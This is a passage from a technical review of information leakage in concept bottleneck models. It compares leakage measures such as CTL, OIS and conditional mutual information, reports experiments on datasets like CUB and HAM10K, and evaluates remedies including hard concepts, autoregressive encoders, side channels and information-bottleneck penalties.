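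Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, looked for information about other concepts. They generalised the test in which Mahinpei and colleagues predicted "z is positive" from the scores for x and y. For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict the true value of concept j from the score for concept i, and enter its AUC in a matrix π(ĉ, c). A second matrix, π(c, c), holds the AUCs of networks that receive the true label of concept i instead. The *oracle impurity score* measures how far apart the two matrices are:

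$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. OIS is 0 if the matrices agree and can reach 1.

Their second measure, the *niche impurity score* (NIS), is meant to detect information spread over several scores. For each concept, they remove the scores whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold and try to predict the concept from the rest. NIS is the resulting AUC, averaged over all concepts and thresholds. A value of 0.5 means that the remaining scores contain no information about the concept, and 1 means that they determine it. Since neither OIS nor NIS uses the task label, both miss the code in the coin example.

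Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as the conditional information I(y; ĉ | c), where c now stands for the true concept labels. This is the number of bits that all the scores together add about the answer once all the true labels are known. In the coin example, it is 1 bit. The measure excludes interconcept leakage by design, because extra information about another concept adds nothing once that concept's true label is known.

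### An answer that no single score contains

CTL examines one concept at a time, and ICL examines pairs of concepts without the task label, so a code can leak information that neither detects. Suppose there are two concepts and a task label, all three independent fair coins. The second concept's score is 1 if the concept is true and 0 if it is false. The first concept's score is still 0.9 or 0.8 if the concept is true and 0.2 or 0.1 if it is false, but it now takes the higher value in each pair when either the second concept is true or the task label is 1, but not both.

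This rule is called exclusive-or. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) gives it as the standard example of *synergy*, in which two variables carry no information about a third separately but 1 bit together. Here, a score of 0.9 is equally common with either task label and with either value of the second concept. Neither score carries information about the task label or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both 0. A head that receives both scores can still find the task label every time, because 0.9 means that the label is 1 when the second concept is false and 0 when it is true.

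The measures give these values on the two examples, assuming a head that makes full use of the code:

| Measure | One concept (coin example) | Two concepts (exclusive-or) |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1 | 0 |
| ICL | does not apply | 0 |
| OIS | 0 | 0 |
| NIS | about 0.5 (no leakage) | about 0.5 (no leakage) |
| Surplus accuracy Λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intervention score S_int | 0 | 0 |
| Makonnen and colleagues' measure | 1 bit | 1 bit |

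By definition, Makonnen and colleagues' measure detects the exclusive-or code, because knowing the true concepts leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer and also knowing the scores removes it. In practice, estimating that bit requires training a classifier to find the code. With 112 concepts there are 6,216 possible pairs, and neither score in the right pair is useful alone. XGBoost, the classifier that Makonnen and colleagues recommend, builds decision trees by repeatedly choosing the split that gives the largest immediate improvement, and in an exclusive-or problem the first split gives none.

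Ordinary training may rarely produce an exclusive-or code, since the encoder and the head would have to learn both halves of it together. The risk is probably greater if developers add CTL to the training loss, as Moreau and colleagues do, because CTL would not penalize such a code.

### How well the measures work on trained models

Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that ordinary evaluation could not distinguish. They used TabularToy, a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' three-coordinate task with correlated coordinates, and two collections of computer-generated images of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes.

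| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

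In the last pair, both models identify every concept and every answer correctly. A head trained on the true concepts is also 100% accurate here, so an S_int of 0.674 means that the second model's accuracy falls to about 33% when a user replaces all its concept predictions with the true values. Since the predictions were already correct, this can only have changed values such as 0.8 to 1. The model behaves much like the artificial coin example.

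In all three pairs, CTL and ICL correctly identified the leakier model with little uncertainty, while the error margins of OIS were too wide to tell which model leaked more. Surplus accuracy would have been 0 for all six models because the concept sets are complete.

Parisini and colleagues then trained at least 60 models on each of eight datasets, with soft or logit concepts and many values of λ, and correlated each measure with S_int. The datasets included CUB and HAM10K. The version of HAM10K they used has 6,498 images of skin lesions and 18 concepts, and the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones.

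| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
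| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlates more strongly with S_int than OIS does on all eight datasets, and its correlation is statistically significant on each. Parisini and colleagues make the same claim for CTL and ICL together, but OIS does slightly better than ICL on three datasets. A correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 70% of the variation in S_int and one of 0.49 for about a quarter, so on the skin lesions CTL only roughly predicts the effect of corrections. Much of the correlation may also come from λ, since a low λ raises both CTL and S_int. CTL might therefore be less useful for choosing between two models with the same λ than one would expect from the table.

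Hard models provide another check, since Parisini and colleagues hold that they cannot leak by construction. CTL and ICL were close to 0 for hard models, but OIS was about as high for them as for clearly leaky ones, and NIS was higher still. Part of the reason may be that OIS also counts missing information, so a detector's mistakes worsen its value even when they are unrelated to leakage. NIS has no baseline from the true concepts.

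"By construction" is a little too strong, though. If a tail detector misses tails mostly on cats, even its 0s and 1s carry information about the animal that the true tail labels lack. CTL would rightly count this as leakage.

### Difficulties of estimation

No one can compute mutual information directly from a trained model, so every number above is an estimate. Parisini and colleagues estimate it from the distances between neighbouring data points. This works well for one or two variables at a time, which is a practical reason to define CTL and ICL on single scores and pairs. In many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far apart, and the estimates are biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. The entropies in ICL's denominator also depend partly on how the method handles continuous scores, because a score that can take any value between 0 and 1 has no finite entropy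 in the coin-toss sense.

Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers instead of measuring distances. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, the other from the true concepts and the scores together, and the leakage estimate is the difference between their average losses. They tested this on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts, constructing the "predicted" scores from formulas to control how much information leaked. The estimates mostly followed the true trend. XGBoost was the most reliable classifier, while random forests, another tree-based method, often produced negative estimates.

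The estimate can be negative, even though information is never negative, because classifiers learn imperfectly. Apart from chance, a classifier's average loss on new data is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, and imperfect learning makes it higher. The second classifier has twice as many inputs, so its problem is harder to learn. If its loss exceeds the true uncertainty by more than the first classifier's does, the estimate comes out too small or even negative. A low estimate can therefore mean either that little information leaks or that the classifier failed to detect the leakage. Makonnen and colleagues' results also come entirely from artificial data.

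CTL can be too low even without estimation error, because the information a detector loses through its mistakes offsets the information it leaks. The wing detector that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits about four bird species, while the true label carries 1 bit. Such a detector could leak up to 0.47 bits about the species before its CTL rose above 0. I(y; ĉ | c) avoids this problem because it measures only the information the scores add to the true labels.

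Averaging across concepts can also hide leakage. If one of 112 concept scores completely revealed the answer, while its true label was uninformative and the other scores were clean, the model's CTL would be less than 0.01. Parisini and colleagues therefore report CTL for each concept as well, which can help users see which corrections are risky. In one of their dSprites models, leakage was concentrated in some concepts, while others leaked no more than in the cleaner model.

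### A low value from a model that bypasses its concepts

All the measures that examine only the scores assume that the head uses them. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, show what can happen if it doesn't. They built a benchmark of fictional robots whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. Because they wrote the rule, they knew which concepts mattered. In one version, the concept list covers only six of the ten kinds of feet, and 40% of the test robots have feet of a kind that the models never saw in training.

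They compared a standard concept bottleneck model with three newer designs. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector, a probabilistic model (ProbCBM) represents it by a random vector, and an energy-based model (ECBM) trains concept detection and the final prediction together. They also devised a direct test that "corrects" a model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Since these answers stay the same, accuracy should change only if the model relies on something beyond them.

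| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy after receiving its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model appears to have almost no leakage by CTL and ICL. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that before any intervention, it predicts the robot's type directly from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores contain hardly any extra information because this prediction doesn't use them. An intervention makes the model predict from the concepts instead, and its accuracy drops. I(y; ĉ | c) would probably be low for this model as well, since that measure also depends only on what the scores contain.

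The standard model shows the opposite pattern. Its scores carry extra information, but rounding them changes nothing, so its head doesn't use the values between yes and no. Another advantage of the own-answer test is that it doesn't need true concept labels, which are often unavailable. But the evidence is limited, because the CTL and ICL values come from a single training run and the accuracy changes cover only robots whose answers an intervention seemed likely to change.

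None of these measures shows whether a detector responds to the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that OIS and NIS do not distinguish models whose detectors respond to the concept's own region from those whose detectors respond to other regions. Both measures compare scores with true labels on ordinary images, where the two kinds of detector can agree.

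### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to test four suspected causes of leakage. The first is *weak concept supervision*, meaning a small λ in joint training. Leakage fell as λ rose, as Makonnen and colleagues also found in a preliminary experiment with joint models, but it levelled off above 0, at a minimum that depended on the dataset and the form of the scores. Above a λ of about 10, training often went wrong. On TabularToy, only three of five runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each λ of 10, 20 and 50, and on 3dshapes the leakage of soft models rose again, well above its minimum. λ therefore has a best range, which developers can find by measuring leakage at several values.

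The second cause is an *over-expressive score*, one that can represent more than the concept label does, such as a probability or a logit for a yes-or-no concept. Logit models had higher minimum leakage than soft models on every dataset, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. When λ was very low, the two leaked about equally. Parisini and colleagues do consider logits suitable for a concept that really is continuous, such as the width of a joint space.

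The third is an *incomplete concept set*. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained soft models at three levels of λ. Leakage was higher than in models that had all the concepts in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The fourth is a *head too simple for the task*. The same researchers gave soft models a linear head, which can only add up weighted scores, and changed the tasks on three datasets so that the answer depended on combinations of concepts. Leakage was higher in seven of the nine comparisons, again at three levels of λ.

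To check how serious each handicap was, they trained heads on the true concepts alone:

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Head accuracy with all concepts | Head accuracy after removal | Linear head on the changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 1 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.687 |
| dSprites | 2 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.807 |
| 3dshapes | 2 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.859 |
| CUB | 90 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 | not tested |
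| HAM10K | 8 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 | not tested |

With a low λ, models that lacked concepts were still about as accurate on the task as models with the full set, so leakage made up for the missing concepts. With a high λ, their task accuracy fell. The linear heads led to a similar distortion for a different reason. The true concepts determine the answer, but a linear head cannot compute it from them, so training causes the encoder to distort the concept scores until a weighted sum of them is enough. Strong concept supervision generally didn't remove this extra leakage.

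Designers often choose a linear head because its weights are easy to inspect, but if the task isn't linear, the scores those weights multiply lose their meaning.

An incomplete concept set and an overly simple head can both cause high leakage and low accuracy when the head predicts from the true concepts. To tell these causes apart, Parisini and colleagues suggest training increasingly flexible heads on the true concepts. If accuracy rises, the original head was too simple. If no head does well, the concept set is probably incomplete.

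### Concept embedding models

Some designers make the scores more expressive on purpose. *Concept embedding models* (CEMs), which a group led by Espinosa Zarlenga introduced in 2022, are often as accurate as ordinary networks even with few concepts. For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the image, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent", and uses them to calculate a probability ĉᵢ. The head receives a mixture of the two, which moves from the "absent" vector towards the "present" one as the probability rises:

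$$\hat c_i^{\,w} = \hat c_i^{-} + \hat c_i\,\big(\hat c_i^{+} - \hat c_i^{-}\big).$$

If a user sets the concept to "present", ĉᵢ becomes 1 and the head receives only the first vector. To make the model respond well to such corrections, training randomly replaces each probability with the true value at a rate of p_int.

The concept loss applies only to the probability, so the vectors can contain any other information about the image, as long as the model can compute the right probability from them. An intervention does not remove this information, because it selects a vector that the model computed from the same image.

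CTL does not work for these vectors. Subtracting the information in a true label from an estimate for a vector (of 16 numbers, in Parisini and colleagues' models) would mix up leakage with the bias that comes from the number of dimensions. They therefore leave out the baseline and compare CEMs with each other by the average share of the answer that the vectors reveal:

$$\tilde I^{(CT)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{I(\hat c_i^{\,w}, y)}{H(y)}.$$

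Task accuracy rose with this quantity but did not correlate with concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs succeed largely because of concepts-task leakage. They also cite an earlier finding that CEMs on CUB keep essentially the same accuracy when up to 90% of the concepts are missing.

Skirzyński and colleagues found independent evidence in their robot experiment. They trained a simple classifier on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet, for which every foot concept on the list was false, to predict whether the feet were pointed or flat. It was at least 99% accurate in each of four training runs, so the vectors contained the missing concept. But the CEM's head made little use of it. A classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the vectors represented the two groups differently.

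Stronger supervision (a higher λ) reduces interconcept leakage in ordinary concept bottleneck models, but not in CEMs. As λ and p_int rose, the CEM vectors became more informative about both their own concepts and the other concepts, while CTL and ICL for the probabilities ĉᵢ fell. A developer who checked only the probabilities would see leakage falling, even though the vectors that the head uses carried more extra information. Some of this rise could be legitimate on datasets with correlated concepts, since there is no baseline to subtract.

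*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise suggests that CEMs may be less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models because their richer representations amplify leakage. Parisini and colleagues think CEMs may be unsuitable for high-risk uses, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga defends leaky models that still respond well to corrections.

But a good response to corrections can also come from leakage. For a given image, the vector that matches the true concept value is *aligned* and the other is *unaligned*. A correct intervention always selects the aligned vector, so a model trained with many interventions can lower its loss by putting more information about the answer into that vector. Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage*. For example, in a photograph of a dog, the vector for "fur present" might also encode "dog", while the vector for "fur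 absent" encodes nothing useful. Setting "fur" to "present" then improves the answer because the selected vector encodes "dog", not because fur is evidence for a dog.

To measure this, Parisini and colleagues subtract the information about the answer in the unaligned vectors from that in the aligned ones, and add up the results for the "present" and "absent" vectors:

$$\tilde I^{(align)} = \sum_{s \in \{+,-\}} \left[ \tilde I^{(CT)}\big(\hat c^{\,s\,(aligned)}, y\big) - \tilde I^{(CT)}\big(\hat c^{\,s\,(unaligned)}, y\big) \right].$$

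The result can range from −2 to 2, and 0 means no alignment leakage. It was clearly different from 0 on TabularToy and CUB, and larger at high λ and p_int. Alignment leakage did not appear on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K. Alignment leakage may help explain why CEMs respond well to corrections mainly when their training included interventions. CEMs with severe leakage can reach an S_int of 0, the same as a hard model.

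## Can leakage be removed, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is to combine hard concepts with independent training, so that the head receives only 0s and 1s and learns from true concept labels. The encoder then gets no training signal to develop a code. If it outputs 0.97 for "fur" and 0.99 for "tail", the head receives 1 for both and cannot use the difference.

Restricting concepts to zeros and ones would not be enough by itself to remove leakage. The 112 hard concepts of a CUB model can carry up to 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. A jointly trained encoder and head could use eight concepts to encode the species and still predict the other 104 correctly.

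### Hard models on birds and hospital records

Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft models on CUB and on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. On MIMIC-III, the models predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs depart from normal. The 22 concepts are conditions such as "severe hypotension", which adds 3 points, and "mild fever", which adds 1. The concept set is complete for both datasets.

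Concept accuracy here is unusually strict because it is the share of examples for which *all* concepts are right. If mistakes were independent, a model that got each bird concept right 97% of the time would get all 112 right in only about 3% of photographs.

| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Records: all concepts right | Records: score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
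| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The hard model with an *autoregressive* encoder, which predicts the concepts one after another, identifies 81.7% of the birds, almost as many as the joint model with λ = 0.01 (82.1%). It gets all the concepts right in 81.4% of photographs, compared with 0.1% for the joint model.

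Leakage cannot be the whole explanation for the poor concept accuracy of soft models, though Havasi and colleagues attribute it to leakage. The soft independent model and the plain hard model have encoders trained the same way, on concept labels alone, yet the hard model gets all the bird concepts right in 68.0% of photographs and the soft model in only 48.1%. The most likely reason is that the hard model trained for 150 passes over the photographs and the soft one for 60. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, the two models' concept accuracy is about equal. The hard models for birds also had a more flexible head.

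The intervention curves are better evidence. As Havasi and colleagues corrected more groups of concepts, the sequential and joint soft models quickly became less accurate, and they still made errors even after every concept was corrected. The soft independent model and both hard models improved, and the autoregressive hard model performed best on both datasets.

### Predicting concepts one after another

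A plain hard model treats concepts as independent, a weakness that a soft model's head can compensate for. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a mammal or a reptile, and the encoder gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each. The hard model then assigns a quarter of the probability to an animal with both and another quarter to an animal with neither. No such animals appeared in the head's training data, so its predictions for them are arbitrary. A soft model's head can learn that 0.5 for each concept means "one or the other".

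The autoregressive encoder predicts "fur" from the image and draws a 0 or 1 with that probability. It then predicts "scales" from the image *and* the value it drew for "fur", and continues through the list:

$$P(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

If the encoder drew "fur", the probability of "scales" falls to nearly zero. The encoder produces 200 complete lists this way, and the model averages the head's predictions over them.

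An intervention needs an extra step, since a user may correct a concept late in the list after the model has already drawn the earlier ones. The model sets the corrected concept in every list and weights each list by the probability of the corrected value given that list's earlier values. If the user sets "scales" to 1, the lists with "fur" get a weight near 0. Correcting one concept therefore also corrects related ones, which helps explain why this model responds so well to interventions.

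The result on CUB makes the method look somewhat better than it is. All photographs of a species share the same 112 labels, so at most 200 combinations occur, and an encoder that learns these combinations has nearly learned to identify the species. This is probably why the method's two accuracies are so close. The encoder may also infer wing colour from beak shape. That isn't leakage, because the true labels contain the same correlation, but it means the encoder can predict "black wings" without using the wings in the photograph.

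### A side channel for what the concepts omit

An autoregressive encoder does not help if the concept set is incomplete. For this case, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of hidden yes-or-no units, z, which the encoder also computes from the image. They train the model to maximize

$$\log P(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P(z \mid x)}\big[ P(y \mid c, z) \big].$$

The first term fits the encoder to the concept labels. In the second, the head predicts the answer from the *true* concepts and the hidden units, so the hidden units help only by adding information that the true concepts lack. Neither term rewards the encoder for putting that information in the concept scores.

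The user can also switch the side channel off. A small additional network learns to predict the hidden units from the concepts alone. The model averages its outputs over those predictions, so the final output depends only on the named concepts.

Havasi and colleagues tested this by withholding groups of concepts during training. With the side channel on, the hard model was as accurate as a leaky joint model that had the same concepts. With it off, the model was no more accurate than a hard model without a side channel. Corrections on the hospital records worked exactly as well as in a model with the full concept set, but on the bird data they worked less well for the first one or two groups and then caught up.

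Comparing the two modes also yields a *completeness score*, the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}.$$

In the earlier example with four equally common birds, "black wings" supplies 1 of 2 bits, so C is 0.5. A score of 1 means the image adds nothing to the concepts. To estimate C, Havasi and colleagues add H(y) to the model's average log-probability for the correct answer, once with the side channel off and once with it on, and divide the first result by the second. The estimate can be too high, because a side channel that fails to capture the missing information makes the denominator too small. On CUB, the score reached 1 before the accuracy of a head given the true concepts stopped rising. Some concepts, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help to identify the bird but are not visible in the photograph, so they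 don't affect what the image can add.

Side channels are more harmful in other models. Verghese and colleagues trained soft models with a side channel on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198, a small increase, but corrections should lower the loss. Unlike Havasi and colleagues, they trained the head on predicted concepts, so the hidden units could adapt to the encoder's mistakes. In an example from their proof, a hidden unit records whether the predicted concept differs from a missing one, and the head combines this unit with the predicted concept to recover the missing one. When a user corrects a wrong prediction, the hidden unit still reflects the original prediction, so the head gets the missing concept wrong.

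Adding a loss term for the answer with all concepts corrected turned the harm into a slight benefit (−0.0019). But in 91.2% of the random correction orders, the model was at some point worse than before any correction. Adding a penalty on each harmful step reduced this share to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

### Early remedies that failed

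Mahinpei and colleagues had already tried three less drastic remedies in 2021, all of which kept soft concepts. One was to train the encoder without the task label, but this did not prevent leakage in their test with odd and even digits.

Another experiment added an unnamed unit to the model in the task where the answer depends on the signs of three coordinates but only two have labels. The unit was meant to encode the sign of the unlabeled coordinate, z, so that the two named scores would not. The named scores still predicted the sign of z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, compared with 0.75 and 0.74 without the extra unit. This is a partial success, since even a model with all three concepts had AUCs of 0.64 and 0.66.

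The free unit predicted the sign of z with an average AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, which Mahinpei and colleagues interpreted as a failure to align with the missing concept. The unit may have aligned better than that average suggests, because training does not fix the sign of an unlabelled unit, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1 with the sign reversed. Even so, joint training with soft scores does not prevent the named units from carrying the same information, whereas Havasi and colleagues' head learns from true labels.

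The remaining remedy was *concept whitening*, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020. It rotates the output of a network layer so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis, and removes the correlations between axes. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to recognize digits below 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but gave "is a 3" no axis. The model passed the standard checks for purity. Yet a small network given any single axis could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no".

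Whitening fails partly because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If one score is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero, although the first determines the second. Each "axis" in an image network is also a whole map of values, which the standard checks reduce to one number. In the model's final layer, "is a 1" had a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" had a weight of 0.056, although both matter equally to the task.

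### Do hard concepts leak?

Parisini and colleagues hold that hard models cannot leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may be a problem with any form of concept, because even random yes-or-no concepts helped a head tell odd digits from even ones. But the head in that test received the correct concept labels, with no encoder involved, so the result shows only that meaningless concepts can support fairly accurate answers without any leakage.

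A hard *encoder* can leak if its mistakes are correlated with the class. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, the two are equally common, and every animal has a tail. The detector finds the tail on 95% of the dogs but only 60% of the cats. The true "tail" label can't help distinguish them, but a head trained on the detector's 0s and 1s can predict "cat" whenever the detector finds no tail and be right 67.5% of the time. With ten such concepts whose errors are independent within each class, it could be right about 93% of the time.

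This leakage occurs even though every concept value is 0 or 1. An independently trained head cannot learn to use it, because its training data contain no cats without tails. The protection therefore comes from combining hard concepts with independent training, which is what Parisini and colleagues mean by a hard model. A developer who makes the concepts hard but trains the head on the encoder's output loses part of this protection.

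Little information can leak when the encoder is accurate, since only its mistakes can carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues measured CTL values near 0 for hard models, which is consistent with this, although CTL can miss leakage in an encoder that makes mistakes.

### Penalizing extra information

Hard models discard extra information just before the head. A newer approach keeps graded scores and trains the encoder not to put extra information into them. It draws on the *information bottleneck*, an idea from 2000 for finding a representation that keeps what is relevant to a target and discards the rest.

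*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that ordinary training rewards a score for containing its concept but never penalizes it for containing anything else. Its *minimal concept bottleneck models* penalize I(ĉⱼ; X | cⱼ), the information that a score carries about the image beyond the true label. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty takes a simple form. Each score gets a target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and up to constant factors the loss is

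$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j \big(g_j(x) - t_j\big)^2.$$

Two photographs with the same label for "fur" have the same target, so training penalizes any difference between their scores. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. A head could otherwise amplify even a tiny gap between two scores, but the noise makes a gap of 0.02 practically useless.

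To measure the remaining leakage, the paper deliberately leaves some properties out of the concept set. It then reports how much of the uncertainty about those properties the scores remove when the true concepts are already known. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and the task is to name an object's shape. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

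| Dataset | Omitted information: ordinary model | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Task accuracy: ordinary model | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
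| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, a strong penalty removes the omitted information completely, and accuracy falls to about what the concepts can support. The weak penalty on Shapes3D suggests that the measure can miss leakage. The scores remove only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted properties (the colours of the floor and the wall), yet the model still classifies every shape correctly. Presumably the scores no longer encode the colours but still encode the shape itself, which is the leak that matters most.

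On the photographs, much of the extra information remains. The paper suggests that the encoder network may not be powerful enough, which is consistent with the form of the penalty. If the concept is present with probability p given the image, the score that minimizes the squared distance is 3(2p − 1). The score therefore still contains the encoder's uncertainty and anything it reveals about the answer. Encoders are right about every concept on MPI3D and Shapes3D, about 98% of them on AwA2, 96% on CUB and only 85% on CIFAR-10. The share of the extra information that the strong penalty removes falls in the same order, from all of it to about a twentieth, although the difference on CUB is within the margin of error.

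On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting concepts in minimal models trained with a weak or medium penalty reduced errors more than correcting them in autoregressive hard models, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. The corrected scores, 3 and −3, are also values the head was trained on.

The paper reports that autoregressive hard models contain about as much omitted information as ordinary ones (28.2% on MPI3D), but it measures this information before the conversion to 0s and 1s. The autoregressive models' accuracy on MPI3D is 24.2%, so the information evidently doesn't reach the answer.

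Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalize the total information that the scores carry about the image:

$$L_Y + L_C + \beta \, I(X; \hat c).$$

One version of the loss estimates its last term during training, and a second replaces this estimate with the entropy of the concept predictions. Unlike the minimal models, this penalty applies to information that belongs to a concept as well as information that doesn't, so even a perfect score for "black wings" incurs it. The task loss still rewards any information about the answer.

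On CUB, the explicit penalty nevertheless raised the species accuracy of a soft joint model from 70.8% to 72.6% and lowered its oracle impurity score from 4.69 to 2.00, out of a maximum of 100. With the most predictive half of the concepts missing, the score fell only from 16.29 to 13.23, so considerable impurity remained. On aPY, another set of photographs with labelled attributes, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%. Corrections steadily improved the regularized models, but the ordinary soft joint model became worse partway through.

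It is less clear that the penalty works for the stated reason. Galliamov and colleagues found no clear pattern across six values of β, and they report that ordinary models sometimes carried less information about the image than the penalized ones. They measured leakage only with OIS and NIS, which miss concepts-task leakage. Their baselines are also weak. Their hard independent model identifies 64.4% of the birds, compared with 79.5% for Havasi and colleagues' model.

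### Narrower remedies

Some other designs address a particular route for leakage. *GlanceNets* is designed to detect inputs that differ from those on which the encoder learned its concepts, so the model can reject them. This helps with domain shift but not with leakage on familiar inputs. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses decision trees as heads and compares the paths that hard and soft concepts produce. Where soft scores extend a path, a developer can see which examples depend on leaked information and decide whether to allow it.

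*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) removes the trainable head, so nothing can learn to decode the scores. It organizes the concepts in two levels, with several descriptive concepts under each concept that people can perceive directly, and reports that this design eliminates leakage. That claim seems too strong, because the design trains the concept predictions on the task label, which is what distorts them in joint models.

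Kalampalikis and colleagues consider another problem, that a head may base its answer on irrelevant concepts. Their structured models let an expert specify which other concepts and which answers each concept may influence. This blocks leakage through an irrelevant concept, but not through one that the answer may legitimately use.

### The price

How much accuracy is lost by removing leakage depends mostly on how much the concepts omit. With a complete set of concepts, the autoregressive hard model is within one percentage point of the best leaky model on CUB. With an incomplete set, any remedy that makes the answer depend only on the named concepts loses the accuracy that came from other information. On MPI3D, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. A side channel recovers this accuracy, but then the concepts explain only part of the answer.

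Adding concepts would help, but each one needs labels. One more concept for the knee x-rays would require a radiologist to judge 36,369 images. Models such as CLIP can supply concept scores with less manual labeling, though Parisini and colleagues expect the resulting models to leak like any sequential model. They advise against a concept-based approach when the concepts are insufficient and no more labels are available.

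Havasi and colleagues' repairs also take longer to train. Multiplying their time per pass by the number of passes gives these approximate totals on one graphics processor:

| Model | Birds | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 53 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hard | 2 hours 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Hard, autoregressive | 4 hours 37 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Hard, autoregressive, with side channel | 4 hours 53 minutes | 2 hours 34 minutes |

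Minimal models add almost nothing to the size of the network, but developers have to train several to find a suitable γ. They normally have no labels for the omitted properties, so they cannot directly measure how much information about those properties remains. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* suggests choosing γ by OIS instead. OIS tracked the omitted information fairly well across that paper's five datasets, but Parisini and colleagues found it too noisy to distinguish leaky models from clean ones.

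## Is leakage always harmful?

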